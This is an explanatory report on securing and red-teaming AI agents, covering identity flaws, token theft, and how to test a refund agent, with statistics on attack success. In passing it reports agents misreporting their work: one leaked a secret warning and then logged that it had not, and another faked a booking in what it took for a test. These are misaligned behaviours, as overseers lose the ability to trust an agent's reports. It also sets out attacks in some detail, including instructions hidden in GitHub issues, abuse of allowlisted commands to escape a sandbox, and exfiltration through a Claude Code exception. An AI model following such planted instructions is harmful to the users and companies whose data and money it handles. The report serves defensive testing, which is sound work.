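Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, calls the non-human identities of applications service principals. In 2026 Microsoft was previewing Entra Agent ID, which gives AI agents identities built on the same foundation, and had created an Agent ID Administrator role for the people who manage them. *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*, from Silverfort, a company that sells identity security, reports a flaw that let people with this role make themselves owners of service principals unrelated to agents. An owner can add a new credential to a service principal and sign in with it. In Silverfort's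 demonstration, a test user took over a service principal that held the Global Administrator role, which controls an organisation's entire area of the platform (its tenant).

Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March 2026, and Microsoft finished fixing it by 9 April. The flaw was in a service for managing agents, and it endangered every other program in the tenant. The demonstration did not involve an AI agent or require anyone to deceive a model. Silverfort found at least one privileged service principal in about 99% of its customers' tenants, so almost all of them had a worthwhile target. Few customers had assigned the new role to anyone yet, which reduced the immediate danger.

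### Forgotten identities and stolen tokens

More than half of the tenants that Silverfort examined used agent identities, and almost half of those, or roughly a quarter of all the tenants, had over 100. Silverfort does not give the number of tenants, and organisations that buy identity security may be larger than average. Some of the identities counted may also belong to agents that nobody uses any more. Jones (2026), in *Security teams increasingly outflanked by AI agents*, reports a similar warning that non-human identities are growing beyond what existing systems can track.

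An orphaned identity is one that nobody is responsible for anymore. When an employee leaves, the shop closes their account but may forget the identity of an agent they built. Even if the agent stopped running months ago, its identity can still issue refunds. If an attacker finds and uses a working credential for it, the remaining staff are unlikely to notice.

Microsoft's documentation provides for owners, sponsors and managers of agents, according to VPNCentral's *Microsoft Fixes Entra Agent ID Administrator Flaw That Could Hijack Service Principals*. These roles help only if somebody names a replacement when a sponsor leaves. A service principal can also be an owner, so an agent can have an owner on record even if no person is responsible for it.

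Okta's survey suggests that many organisations manage agents less consistently than people. Of 292 executives, 34% said their organisation always applied the same security controls to its human workers and its "digital labor force", which includes agents and bots. The remaining 66% could include organisations that usually apply the same controls, or that apply stricter ones to agents, so Okta goes too far in concluding that nearly two-thirds apply weaker controls to agents. In the same survey, 96% of executives were confident that their identity systems could secure non-human identities.

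Long-lived tokens let an attacker who breaks into one supplier also get into its customers' systems. In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent sold by Salesloft. Drift's customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their sales and support records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's account of the thefts (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports that the attackers exported large amounts of data between 8 August and at least 18 August. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the stolen material included refresh tokens, and cites Google's count of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. One-hour access tokens without refresh tokens would have expired long before then.

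The attackers then searched the exported records for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. A company that had put such secrets in its support records could lose control of other systems too. The attackers also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They deleted traces of their Salesforce searches, but the logs remained, so affected companies could still investigate.

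The AI agent's only role in the Drift thefts was to hold the tokens. The attackers used the tokens directly, without needing to trick the model, and could have done the same with tokens from an ordinary calendar program. A tester who sent Drift thousands of hostile messages might have found nothing wrong. The danger depended on how much access customers had granted, how long the tokens lasted and how well Salesloft protected them.

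### When the logs are missing

Microsoft fixed a flaw in Entra ID in July 2025 that could have undermined any AI agent relying on the service, though the flaw itself did not involve agents. Mollema (2025) explains in *One Token to rule them all* that Microsoft's services used "actor tokens" to act for users when communicating with one another. An older Microsoft interface accepted these tokens without properly checking which tenant they came from. Mollema could therefore use a token from a test tenant to act as any user in another tenant, including a Global Administrator. The flaw, listed as CVE-2025-55241, affected every Entra ID tenant, except possibly those in national clouds.

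The tokens lasted 24 hours and nobody could revoke them. Customers' access rules did not apply to them. Microsoft kept no log of issuing them, and reading data through the old interface left no record either. Changes usually left a log entry, but it confusingly combined the impersonated administrator's username with the name of Microsoft's email service.

Mollema tested the flaw only in tenants he was allowed to use and reported it on 14 July. Microsoft released a fix three days later and said it had found no abuse in its internal records. Customers had to rely on that statement because they had no logs of their own that would show whether someone had read their data. Restricting an individual agent to least privilege would not have helped, because a Global Administrator can give any agent new permissions.

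A log can also lack important details even when nobody has broken in. The shop's payment log might show only that the refund agent sent £40 at 2.14 a.m. To investigate a suspected theft, the shop would also need to know which email started the run, which tool calls came before the payment and which user, if any, had delegated permission. Without the email, the shop couldn't tell a theft from an ordinary mistake. But if the log stores every email in full, the shop has another collection of private data to protect.

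### What cloud providers and NIST offer

All three large cloud providers let a customer give an agent a separate identity. In Microsoft Entra Agent ID, an administrator defines a template, called a blueprint, from which the platform creates agent identities. An agent that needs a mailbox can also have an "agent user", which resembles an employee's account. Organisations can apply access rules to agents and manage their identities from creation to removal. An AgentCore agent runs under an AWS role, and an Agent Engine agent runs under a Google service account. In the cases Unit 42 studied, both of these services gave agents broader permissions by default, and customers had to do extra work to get narrower ones.

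NIST is working on guidance that would apply across providers. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposes adapting existing standards to agents, and several of these address problems described above. OAuth governs how tokens are issued and delivered, and the Model Context Protocol already uses it to authorise agents' access to tools. SPIFFE gives a running program a cryptographic identity, so it can prove which program it is without a stored password. SCIM automates creating, updating and removing identities across systems, which could leave fewer of them orphaned. Next Generation Access Control can change permissions in response to events, such as an agent gaining access to a new data source.

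The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's description of a conference session on the project. NIST also collected comments through a separate request for information on securing agents. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises those filings and finds a consensus that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Okta and others wanted each agent to have its own verifiable credentials, limited permissions and a way to revoke its access at machine speed. Okta would profit from selling such a system, but the incidents above support quick revocation.

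The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used sign-in standard, told NIST that users and agents expect finer control than current identity systems can deliver. In the shop's case, OAuth can give an agent permission to issue refunds, but it doesn't by itself make the payment service check that a refund belongs to the customer who complained. A programmer still has to define and enforce that rule.

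In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, but its advice specific to agents is less advanced. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), the second article in a series on agent identity, was published in October. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, includes a summary of the comments, and NCCoE invites more on a rolling basis. (The page uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper has "AI".) The project is meant to produce a practice guide with worked examples, built in NIST's laboratories from commercial products.

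The first stage of the project would cover agents that organisations run internally and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. The shop could use such guidance for its own refund agent, but not to decide how far to trust a customer's shopping agent that requests a refund.

Booth and colleagues also ask how an agent could keep an unalterable log of its actions and intent, and how to link each action to a person's authorisation. Existing techniques can make it hard to change a log unnoticed. Recording intent is harder, because a model may explain a fraudulent refund in words taken from the thief's email. An investigator would do better to rely on the email itself, the tool calls and the token the payment service accepted.

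## How an agent is tested and what the result shows

Before anyone sends the refund agent a hostile email, someone with authority over the shop's systems has to permit the attack in writing. Without that permission, the tester may be committing a crime, even if they mean well. The shop can't authorise attacks on systems it doesn't control, such as the courier's parcel-tracking server or the cloud platform's sign-in service, so the tester has to get those companies' permission or build imitations of their services.

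The permission should also set the scope: which version of the agent, which mailbox and identities, which dates, and which actions are off limits, such as opening real customers' files. It should name a person to phone if something goes wrong. Technical barriers also need to enforce the scope. Without them, a test can reach real organisations, as happened in the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026.

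### Inventory, threat model and copy

The tester next lists everything the agent can do and everyone who can influence it. For each tool, the list gives the inputs, the identity whose token the tool uses and the permissions of that identity's role. The tester can start from the engineers' description of the agent but should check it against the cloud platform's records, because a role may contain permissions that nobody remembers granting. At the shop, this check would reveal the overnight agent's administrator role before the first trial. The list also records the model's version, the standing instructions and the tool descriptions, since the results will apply only to that combination.

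The tester uses this list to write a threat model, which gives each attacker a starting position, a goal and an observable sign of success. The tester has to define that sign before the test, or they may be tempted to count any strange reply as a break-in.

| Attacker | Starting position | Goal | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | Can email the shop | Collect another customer's refund | The payment service records a payment to the tester's account |
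| Customer | Has a login and one order | Learn another customer's address | The address appears in a reply |
| Dishonest courier | Controls the tracking tool's description and answers | Collect payment histories | The courier's server receives one |
| Former employee | Kept an old token | Issue refunds | The payment service accepts the token |

The shop also has to decide how much to tell the tester. A thief sees only the agent's replies, so a tester who sees only those replies works under realistic conditions but may spend most of a week guessing how the refund tool works. If the shop can afford only a few days of testing, it will usually learn more by giving the tester the code.

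The trials need a copy of the agent that cannot pay out real money. The copy should have the same model, instructions and permissions as the original, but use invented customers and a payment service that records requests without carrying them out. If an engineer tidies up the overnight role's permissions while making the copy, the test will miss the shop's worst problem.

A copy can also fail by looking fake. In June 2026 the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea published a joint evaluation of agents doing ordinary office work. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes how the institutes imitated email, file and database tools, included irrelevant records as a real company's systems would, and disguised file paths that might have revealed the simulation. This mostly worked. But in a flight-booking task, one agent that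 could not open the booking site wrote that it was in a "demo/test environment" and simulated the booking with made-up details. A refund agent that produces similar reasoning might behave better or worse in the test than with real customers.

### Trials and tracing

The tester first sends the copy legitimate emails. If the copy can't pay an ordinary refund, hostile emails won't get a payment out of it either, and the agent will look safe only because it is broken. The tester then tries legitimate but tricky cases, such as two customers called Sarah Jones.

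Then the tester attacks from each position in the threat model, in both the daytime and overnight modes, and runs the whole workflow each time. They reset the agent's memory between attempts, except when testing the memory itself, where they plant a note and check later whether the agent uses it. They read each reply and adjust the next attack accordingly.

Testers need to repeat a promising attack many times. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from their competition on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, but many did not. Suppose 7 of 50 copies of one email make the shop's overnight agent pay the tester. A tester who sent only one copy would probably have concluded that the attack didn't work.

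After an attack succeeds, the tester traces what else it could reach by looking up the token that the payment service accepted, the role behind it, and the records and actions that the role allows. Overnight, the attack could reach all 50,000 customer records. To prove this, the tester only needs to read one invented customer's record through the hijacked agent. The tester also checks whether anyone noticed, because a theft that triggers an alarm within a minute harms the shop less than one that appears as an ordinary line in the morning report.

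### Report, repair and retest

The tester might report that a stranger with an email account can collect another customer's refund, that 7 of 50 attempts succeeded overnight and none of 50 during the day, and that no alarm went off. The tester would also explain that the attack works because the refund tool accepts any bank account and the role permits the payment. The report should also list what the tester did not try, such as attacks through the courier's real server, because a manager might otherwise assume that the server had been tested and found safe.

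An engineer could respond by adding a sentence to the standing instructions telling the model to ignore requests for new bank details. If the tester then sends the email another 50 times and gets no payment, the repair may have worked, but the attack's true success rate could still be nearly 6%, as explained below. Removing the bank account from the tool's inputs deals with the cause.

The retest should include the original attack, new attacks aimed at the repair, and ordinary refunds, to check that the repair hasn't blocked them too. The shop needs to repeat the relevant trials whenever it changes the model, a tool or a role.

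### IBM's two penetration tests

Companies rarely publish detailed tests of their commercial agents, so the account by Eykholt and colleagues is valuable. In 2025, their team at IBM Research tested two unnamed products.

One was an assistant for GitHub, a website where programmers store code in repositories and report faults in posts called issues. When a repository's owner added a special tag to an issue, the assistant copied the repository, read the issue and its comments, and looked for the faulty code. If the owner had enabled editing, it also drafted a correction for a developer to review. It used openly available models that the developers hosted themselves.

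The testers considered two attackers, a contributor who could read the code and open issues, and an owner who could also change the code. Either might try to slip a flaw into someone else's repository, extract private code or take over the machines that ran the assistant. The developers supplied the source code, a diagram of the infrastructure and an isolated copy of the assistant. According to Eykholt and colleagues, this access sped up the work, but a determined attacker could have inferred similar information from outside.

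A contributor's access was enough to corrupt the assistant's work. The assistant compared the error messages in an issue with the code without reproducing the reported fault, and when the two disagreed it often treated the issue as correct. The testers could therefore invent an error and get the assistant to change its own copy of the code to match, which distorted the fix it proposed. They could also hide instructions in an issue's formatting that the assistant would read but the displayed page would not show, so an honest owner might tag the issue without seeing anything wrong. The assistant posted detailed comments even after failed attacks, and anyone could practise on their own repository before attacking a more valuable one.

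Contributors could also take control of the hosting machine. The assistant had a tool that ran commands from an approved list, but several of these commands had little-known features that could start other programs. The testers used these features to run their own code and connect to an outside server. The container meant to confine them had access to internal cloud storage, which held copies of other repositories registered with the assistant.

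The other product let customers of an AI service build and publish their own agents. The testers assumed the attacker was an ordinary user. They left out the trivial case of a user who publishes a deliberately harmful agent, and looked for ways to break out of the agent into the company's systems. They found two, because the platform ran users' code through both a programming tool and a feature for building new tools. When the testers asked for code that would give them remote control of the machine, the model flagged the code as potentially unsafe but still wrote and ran it. The tool-building feature had a debugging page that ran code without involving the model, so a model that refused such requests would not have prevented an attack through that page.

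The container on this platform could contact any outside address. It held security certificates and the addresses of internal services, which could have helped an attacker extend an attack. Files also survived from one session to the next, so one user might have been able to read another user's files. The testers reported their findings to the people responsible.

Afterwards they asked the developers which protections they had relied on. The GitHub assistant's team said that a user who tags an issue is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But owners can't meaningfully consent to instructions they cannot see. The team had also relied on a command filter, but its fixed patterns could not cover everything an approved command might do. The third protection was the existing cloud infrastructure, which had hosted ordinary applications safely and was monitored for unusual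 behaviour. The monitoring did not flag the agent's actions because they came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address.

Eykholt and colleagues recommend treating all code that an agent runs as untrusted, limiting its network connections to named destinations and deciding its access separately for each task. They also recommend logging the agent's intermediate steps, which the developers had not always done.

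Two tests by one company's team show that some professionally built agents had serious flaws in 2025 and that three plausible protections failed, but not how common such flaws are. The paper doesn't explain how the team chose the products, and a team might prefer to write about tests that found something. Even if the products had been a random sample, two failures out of two would be consistent with only about 22% of such products having flaws this serious. The tests are also more than a year old, and the paper gives no attack success rates, so readers can't use it to compare those agents with current ones.

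### What a failed attack proves

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

When every attempt in a test fails, the tester still needs to estimate how high p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, could be. Testers usually report a 95% upper bound, which is the value of p at which all n attempts would fail only 5% of the time, or (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For 300 failed attempts the bound is about 1%, and for larger tests it is close to 3/n.

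| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success if the true rate is 1% | 95% upper bound on the true rate after no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 6% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 1% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 0.1% |

One failed attempt is very little evidence of how often an attack would succeed, since even an email that works 19 times out of 20 will sometimes fail on the first try.

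The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, participants could watch how an agent responded before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. Successes made up 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Both percentages are correct, so a company could make its agent look safer by quoting the smaller one.

Repeating similar attacks can make a test look larger than it is. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports no successful attacks on Fable 5.1 with full safeguards in 110 browser scenarios, each attempted ten times. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 0.3%. If the ten attempts at each scenario always had the same result, the test would amount to only 110 observations, and the bound would be 2.7%. The appropriate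 bound is probably between these two figures.

A combined success rate can hide the attacks that do the most damage. If 20% of attempts make the refund agent send an unwarranted £40, and 0.5% make it pay out £20,000 over a night, the average loss per attempt is £8 for the frequent attack and £100 for the rare one. Engineers who were given only the combined rate would work on the wrong problem.

### Attackers who learn

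Both calculations assume that each attempt has the same chance of success and that the attacker learns nothing useful from one attempt for the next. Neither assumption holds for an attacker who studies the agent's replies. The 1% bound after 300 failed attempts applies only to more attacks of the same kind, while this attacker is looking for a different kind.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured this effect early on. It used a public collection of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks to attack the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to such attacks. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reported in January 2025 that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and British colleagues then developed new attacks against this model using some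 of the office tasks, and tested them on others. The best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked on the travel, messaging and banking tasks, although they weren't designed for them.

CAISI also repeated attacks on five tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to holding a user's files to ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% after 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success on every task, 25 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded. Some tasks were evidently much harder than others, and more attempts did little to change that. The model is now so old that the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the method remains sound.

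In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the developers of most of these defences had originally reported rates near zero. This shows that the original tests had mostly measured resistance to attacks the developers already knew about. It does not show that an ordinary thief would succeed as often, because the researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power.

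Anthropic's system card contains a more recent comparison. Gray Swan ran two versions of an automated attacker against Claude models in the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each scenario. The stronger version had trained for longer on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success. The last column shows the results with Anthropic's detectors, which check tool outputs for planted instructions. All three models used extended reasoning.

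| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7%, 27 of 40 | 90.9%, 40 of 40 | 18.2%, 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3%, 31 of 40 | 56.9%, 38 of 40 | 12.8%, 36 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3%, 7 of 40 | 19.5%, 36 of 40 | 15.8%, 35 of 40 |

A buyer who saw only the older result might have considered Opus 5 fairly safe. The attempts were clearly not independent, because a uniform 2.7% chance of success would have produced at least one success in nearly all 40 scenarios, and the older attacker succeeded in only 27. The detectors reduced the share of successful attempts on Opus 5 by four-fifths, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario. Such detectors are more useful to a company that blocks a sender after a few suspicious emails than to one that accepts 200.

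In the tests of Fable 5.1, Anthropic's other safety filters passed many requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every success by the stronger attacker came through a response from Opus 4.8. A tester who recorded only the product's name would have attributed those successes to the wrong model. Gray Swan also found that some runs in earlier system cards had used extended reasoning but were labeled as not using it, so even specialists can get a setting wrong.

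Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test rather than a forecast, because it practised on the same scenarios that it later attacked. Real attackers usually don't know their target so well, and repeated attempts may give them away. That reasoning is fair for the shop's agent, which nobody outside can copy, but weaker for a public product such as the GitHub assistant, where an attacker could practise in private for as long as they liked.

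Test collections also need new attacks to stay useful. The Decoder reported a 15-attempt success rate of 2.0% against Opus 5 on a different Gray Swan benchmark. By September, the rate had risen to 4.8%. Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks in the meantime, though other changes to the set-up may also have contributed.

Test results depend on which model the attacks were developed against, as well as on how old the attacks are. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that attacks developed against weaker models tended not to work on more robust ones. In the data from Dziemian and colleagues, none of the sampled attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A tester who downloads attacks developed on a weak model may therefore get a clean result that is little evidence of the agent's security.

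Most of these tests put a model in a simulated setting. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a newer three-week contest that pays for successful attacks on production agents, including the software around the model. This comes closer to what the shop needs to know, although it still wouldn't test the shop's own permissions.

### What governments learned by testing together

Government institutes have tested agents jointly, mainly to work out how such tests should be done. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third of these exercises, with participants from eight countries and the European Commission. Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which tested two models on about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. In its best language, one model handled about 57% of the tasks safely, and the other about 35%. Pass rates had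 reached about 99% in an earlier exercise based on conversation. That exercise used different models and subjects, so the comparison is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots.

The exercise also tested two models as judges, since people cannot read thousands of long records. The judges disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were more lenient. A judge that is wrong this often cannot measure a 1% success rate, because its errors would outnumber the real successes. For payments, the shop can avoid this problem by checking whether the imitation payment service recorded a transfer. It is harder to check automatically whether a reply reveals too much about a customer, so a person should read at least a sample of the replies.

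In UK-led testing of hacking ability, UK AISI and its partners varied the test settings for two models. They found that faults in the test machines affected 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed. These tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have made the models look less capable than they were.

The later evaluation by Baek and colleagues tested whether three models could complete 12 routine tasks without exposing private data when no attacker was involved. Each model attempted each task ten times. The Singaporean and Korean institutes agreed on the tasks and scoring but built their test systems separately. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, the best model completed 58% of runs correctly and safely in Singapore's system and 35% in Korea's. It was almost perfectly safe in both, so the difference came from how often it finished the work correctly. A success rate therefore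 applies to a model in a particular set-up, and the shop's own agent would be a different set-up.

In one task, which closely resembled the shop's, a customer asked for a refund, and the company's records contained an internal warning about that customer that the agent was supposed to keep secret. In one run, the agent noted the rule, told the customer about the warning anyway, and then recorded that it had not revealed the warning. A tester who relied on the agent's summary would have marked the run as safe. Baek and colleagues recommend judging an agent by what it sent and which tools it called.

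They also scored safety separately from success. In a task about a late delivery, two of the models gave customers correct help in every run in Singapore's system, but never met all the safety criteria. An agent can look safe because it stopped before it could do harm. If the refund agent crashes before it writes to the customer, the tester should exclude that run from the leak figures and report how often such crashes occurred.

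### Whether testing can make up for a weak design

Some critics would say that this testing measures a design already known to be unsafe. As long as a model receives instructions and untrusted text in the same stream, a tester will find one wording that works, an engineer will block it, and an attacker will find another. Dziemian and colleagues themselves call for architectural defences that would limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from steering it. On this view, the shop should spend its money on redesigning the refund tool, because even a perfect test report doesn't change the agent.

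The critics are right that testing alone repairs nothing, and they are right about repairs that only reword the instructions. But design limits can also fail. On paper, the GitHub assistant already had an approved list of commands, a container and a human who reviewed its corrections. Eykholt and colleagues attacked all three safeguards, which the developers had trusted, and found that they failed.

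Limits enforced in ordinary code are also much easier to test than a model's resistance to persuasion. The tester can leave the model out and send tool calls directly to the refund tool, as if an attacker already controlled the model's output. They can request a refund on someone else's order, a refund larger than the price, a second refund on the same order and a payment after the nightly limit. The code should reject each of these every time. A few dozen well-chosen calls can therefore answer questions that 300 hostile emails would leave open. The tester may still miss a bug in the code, but clever wording in an email can't get around a check that doesn't use the email's text.

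If the shop sends refunds only to the original card and caps them at £2,000 a night, and the tester confirms that both limits hold, the shop can lose no more than £2,000 a night through this tool, even if the model obeys every planted instruction. Trials with hostile emails would still help estimate how often an attack might succeed. Leaks of private data in replies are harder to limit, because the agent has to write to customers and no simple rule separates a helpful sentence from a leak. The shop can restrict which records the agent reads, but for the remaining risk it has to rely on an estimated success rate or have an employee approve the replies.

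## What testers need to know and how they can learn it

The shop could get its refund agent tested by teaching a web tester about language models or a machine-learning engineer about security. Which takes longer depends on how much of agent testing is new, and the people who do it disagree about that.

### Old flaws or a new skill

Finch (2026) argues in *Old Bugs, New Brains* that most vulnerabilities in agents are old ones in a new form. Finch is an ethical hacker at Packetlabs, which HubSpot hired to test its agents. *AI Red Teaming Explained by AI Red Teamers*, from the bug bounty company HackerOne, similarly describes AI red teaming as mostly ordinary application testing with some new ways to fail.

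*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives this side some academic support. It compares the program around a model to the core of an operating system, which controls what each application may access. Operating systems have kept access control separate from input handling for decades, but in all the agents the paper examined, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that handled input. An attacker who took over the input code could therefore interfere with the file access controls.

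*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, matches eleven real attacks on agents to long-established security principles. One attack involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It asked for a person's approval before running many commands that could send data out, but made an exception for one that checks whether another computer is reachable. That command first looks up the other computer's name, so an instruction hidden in a code file could make the assistant put a stolen password into the name and send it to the attacker's server as part of the lookup. A tester could have spotted this exception without knowing anything about machine learning.

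By the paper's count, all eleven attacks let information flow where it should not, and at least six also violated least privilege. These figures are a little less impressive than they sound, because almost any data theft qualifies as a bad flow of information, and naming the broken principle after an attack is easier than finding the flaw beforehand.

The same paper explains why the old principles fit agents badly. An agent's permissions are hard to list in advance. Its task can also change halfway through, so somebody has to keep translating requests into permissions. A browser can usually identify the address a script came from, but the origin of an instruction in a model's conversation is hard to establish.

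People who think the skill is new base their argument on the way agents mix instructions and data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls attacks that exploit this semantic, because the input is valid in form and does harm through its meaning. A web tester learns to look for stray quotation marks and commands in odd places, but a thief's polite request for a refund contains neither. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says that the boundary between data and control logic collapses entirely in agents, though this is true only inside the model, not in the ordinary code around it.

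The other argument that testers need a new skill is that agents' behaviour varies. The testing firm CYPFER says in *From hype to actual deployment* that testers now have to ask how reliably a flaw works as well as whether it works at all. But it thinks that an attacker's mindset, careful reconnaissance and the ability to explain a technical flaw as a business risk all carry over.

The tasks involved in testing the refund agent divide roughly as follows.

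| Task | How familiar it is |
|---|---|
| Ask the refund tool directly for a refund on someone else's order | Web testers do this every week |
| Work out what the overnight identity can reach | Cloud security staff do this already |
| Break out of the sandbox that runs spreadsheet code | Familiar, though a model may write the code |
| Plant a note that misleads the agent three weeks later | Partly familiar, since websites can also store an attacker's text, but here the model has to retrieve the note and rely on it |
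| Find wording that turns an email into a payment | Mostly new |
| Estimate how often that wording works | New to many security testers, routine for experimental scientists |

The familiar tasks are mainly about working out what an attacker can reach and how to fix it. Most of the new ones are about finding a way past the model and measuring how often it works. People who call agent testing new and people who call it familiar can therefore both be right about the same test, and some commercial claims are closer than they sound. Adversa AI, which sells AI security testing, calls agent testing a fundamentally different discipline from chatbot testing, but estimates that creative prompt-writing makes up only about 20% of the skill required. It attributes the other 80% to systems security, distributed systems and architectural analysis, which are all established subjects. These percentages are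 a vendor's rule of thumb.

*Introducing OSAI* (2026), from the penetration-testing training company OffSec, promotes its AI course by warning that traditional penetration testing is proving insufficient for AI systems. But OffSec's *Why AI Pentesting Is the Wrong Term* reassures testers that many attacks ultimately involve networks and services, and that they don't have to be machine-learning engineers.

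The dispute also affects how companies organise their teams. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) treats AI red-teaming as a specialised branch of traditional red-teaming. It fairly presents the opposing view that AI differs so much from other software that forcing it into existing procedures would impose the wrong structure while the field is still changing fast. It responds that attackers will use whichever weakness is easier to exploit, whether in the model or in the software. This is a strong argument for testing the whole system in one exercise, but one person doesn't have to know everything, because two people with different backgrounds could share the work.

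### What a competent tester can do

The shop could ask a candidate to demonstrate each of the skills below. A list of topics would not help it choose between candidates, because someone can have heard of token exchange without being able to test it.

| Group | A competent tester can |
|---|---|
| Application security | Call each tool directly and check that it refuses other people's orders, excessive amounts and repeated requests; find out what the agent's code can reach; follow an outsider's text through databases, logs and web pages |
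| Cloud identity | List an identity's permissions, including any it could gain through another identity; tell whose authority a request used; show what a stolen token would open, then revoke it and confirm that it no longer works |
| Model and agent behaviour | Mark every point where outside text enters the conversation; change an attack in response to the agent's replies; check whether a planted note affects a later session; distinguish a refusal from a crash |
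| Measurement and reporting | Define success in advance; choose how many attempts to make; separate the effect of a repair from luck; write a finding that an engineer can reproduce and a manager can act on |

The last group is easy to underrate. Suppose a hostile email works in 7 of 50 attempts before a repair and 3 of 50 afterwards. The success rate has more than halved, but if the repair did nothing and the same ten successes fell at random among the 100 attempts, the second batch would still contain three or fewer about 16% of the time. If an engineer wanted to close the case, a competent tester would make more attempts before agreeing.

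There is no agreed standard for how much of this a test must include. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) finds no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of AI red-teaming, and warns that some of it may be more for show than for reducing risk. A tester who can explain why they made 300 attempts, and what those attempts didn't cover, helps guard against this.

### What three kinds of specialist usually lack

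A good web tester would probably find the refund tool's missing checks quickly. They are more likely to go wrong by sending a hostile email only once and moving on when it fails. If the email works, they may report "prompt injection" without discovering that the overnight role gives access to 50,000 customer records.

Many penetration testers already use agents in their work. *Beyond Automation* (2026) surveyed testers and found that 159 of them, or 95.2%, had used tools based on language models at work in the past year. About nine in ten of those users relied mainly on some type of agent. The respondents had a median of only three years' experience, so senior testers may differ. Using an agent to attack a website also doesn't give testers practice at attacking agents themselves.

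A cloud identity engineer would notice the administrator role as soon as they read the permissions. They usually have less experience of approaching a system as an outside attacker would. They may also trust a request because its token is valid, when what matters is which email caused it. They would benefit most from building the loop around a model and watching text turn into a tool call.

The machine-learning engineer may be the only one of the three to think of running the attack 50 times and counting the failures. But they may treat the model as the whole system and have little practice with access control, tokens or the written rules of a penetration test. A literature review that Sinha and colleagues cite shows the same division. None of its 69 papers on conventional red-teaming reported exploiting an AI component. All of its 99 papers on AI red-teaming did, but none covered pre-engagement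 work, scanning, vulnerability analysis or the exploitation of ordinary software. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what working testers can do, and some people have both backgrounds.

### What the NICE framework covers

Employers and colleges in the United States can describe competences with the NICE framework, NIST's catalogue of cybersecurity work. It describes jobs as work roles and broader abilities as competency areas, and breaks both into short statements of what people need to know or do.

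The NICE Framework's AI Security area has moved away from testing. The version 2.0.0 definition, which CISA reproduces, covered securing AI against cyberattacks, containing it and countering its malicious use. That was close to an agent tester's purpose. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) redefined the area as understanding AI systems and using them securely, with the most benefit and the least risk, which would suit almost any careful user of AI. However, it also added 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements to the area, which previously had only a title and a description.

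NIST intended the area to be broad. NIST's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce* explains that more specific tasks, including securing AI, would go into new or existing work roles. The three roles in its *Proposed NICE Framework Component Updates For Public Comment* (2025) covered supply chains, general risk management and learning programmes. *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026) added only the supply-chain role, and this version was still the latest in NIST's *Change Logs* in May 2026. A company that wants to hire an agent tester therefore has to write much of the job description itself.

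US colleges have begun to teach the subject through two programmes backed by the National Security Agency, one on securing AI and the other on using AI in cybersecurity. Slides from a July 2026 webinar, NIST's *Shaping the Future of the Cyber Workforce in the Age of AI* (2026), list ten institutions with a validated programme in using AI and only three with one in securing it. The core of the programme on securing AI includes advanced mathematics, deep learning and adversarial learning, and none of its unit titles mentions agents or cloud identity. The mathematics is useful for attacking a model's training or trying to copy its internal values, but a tester of the refund agent needs much less of it.

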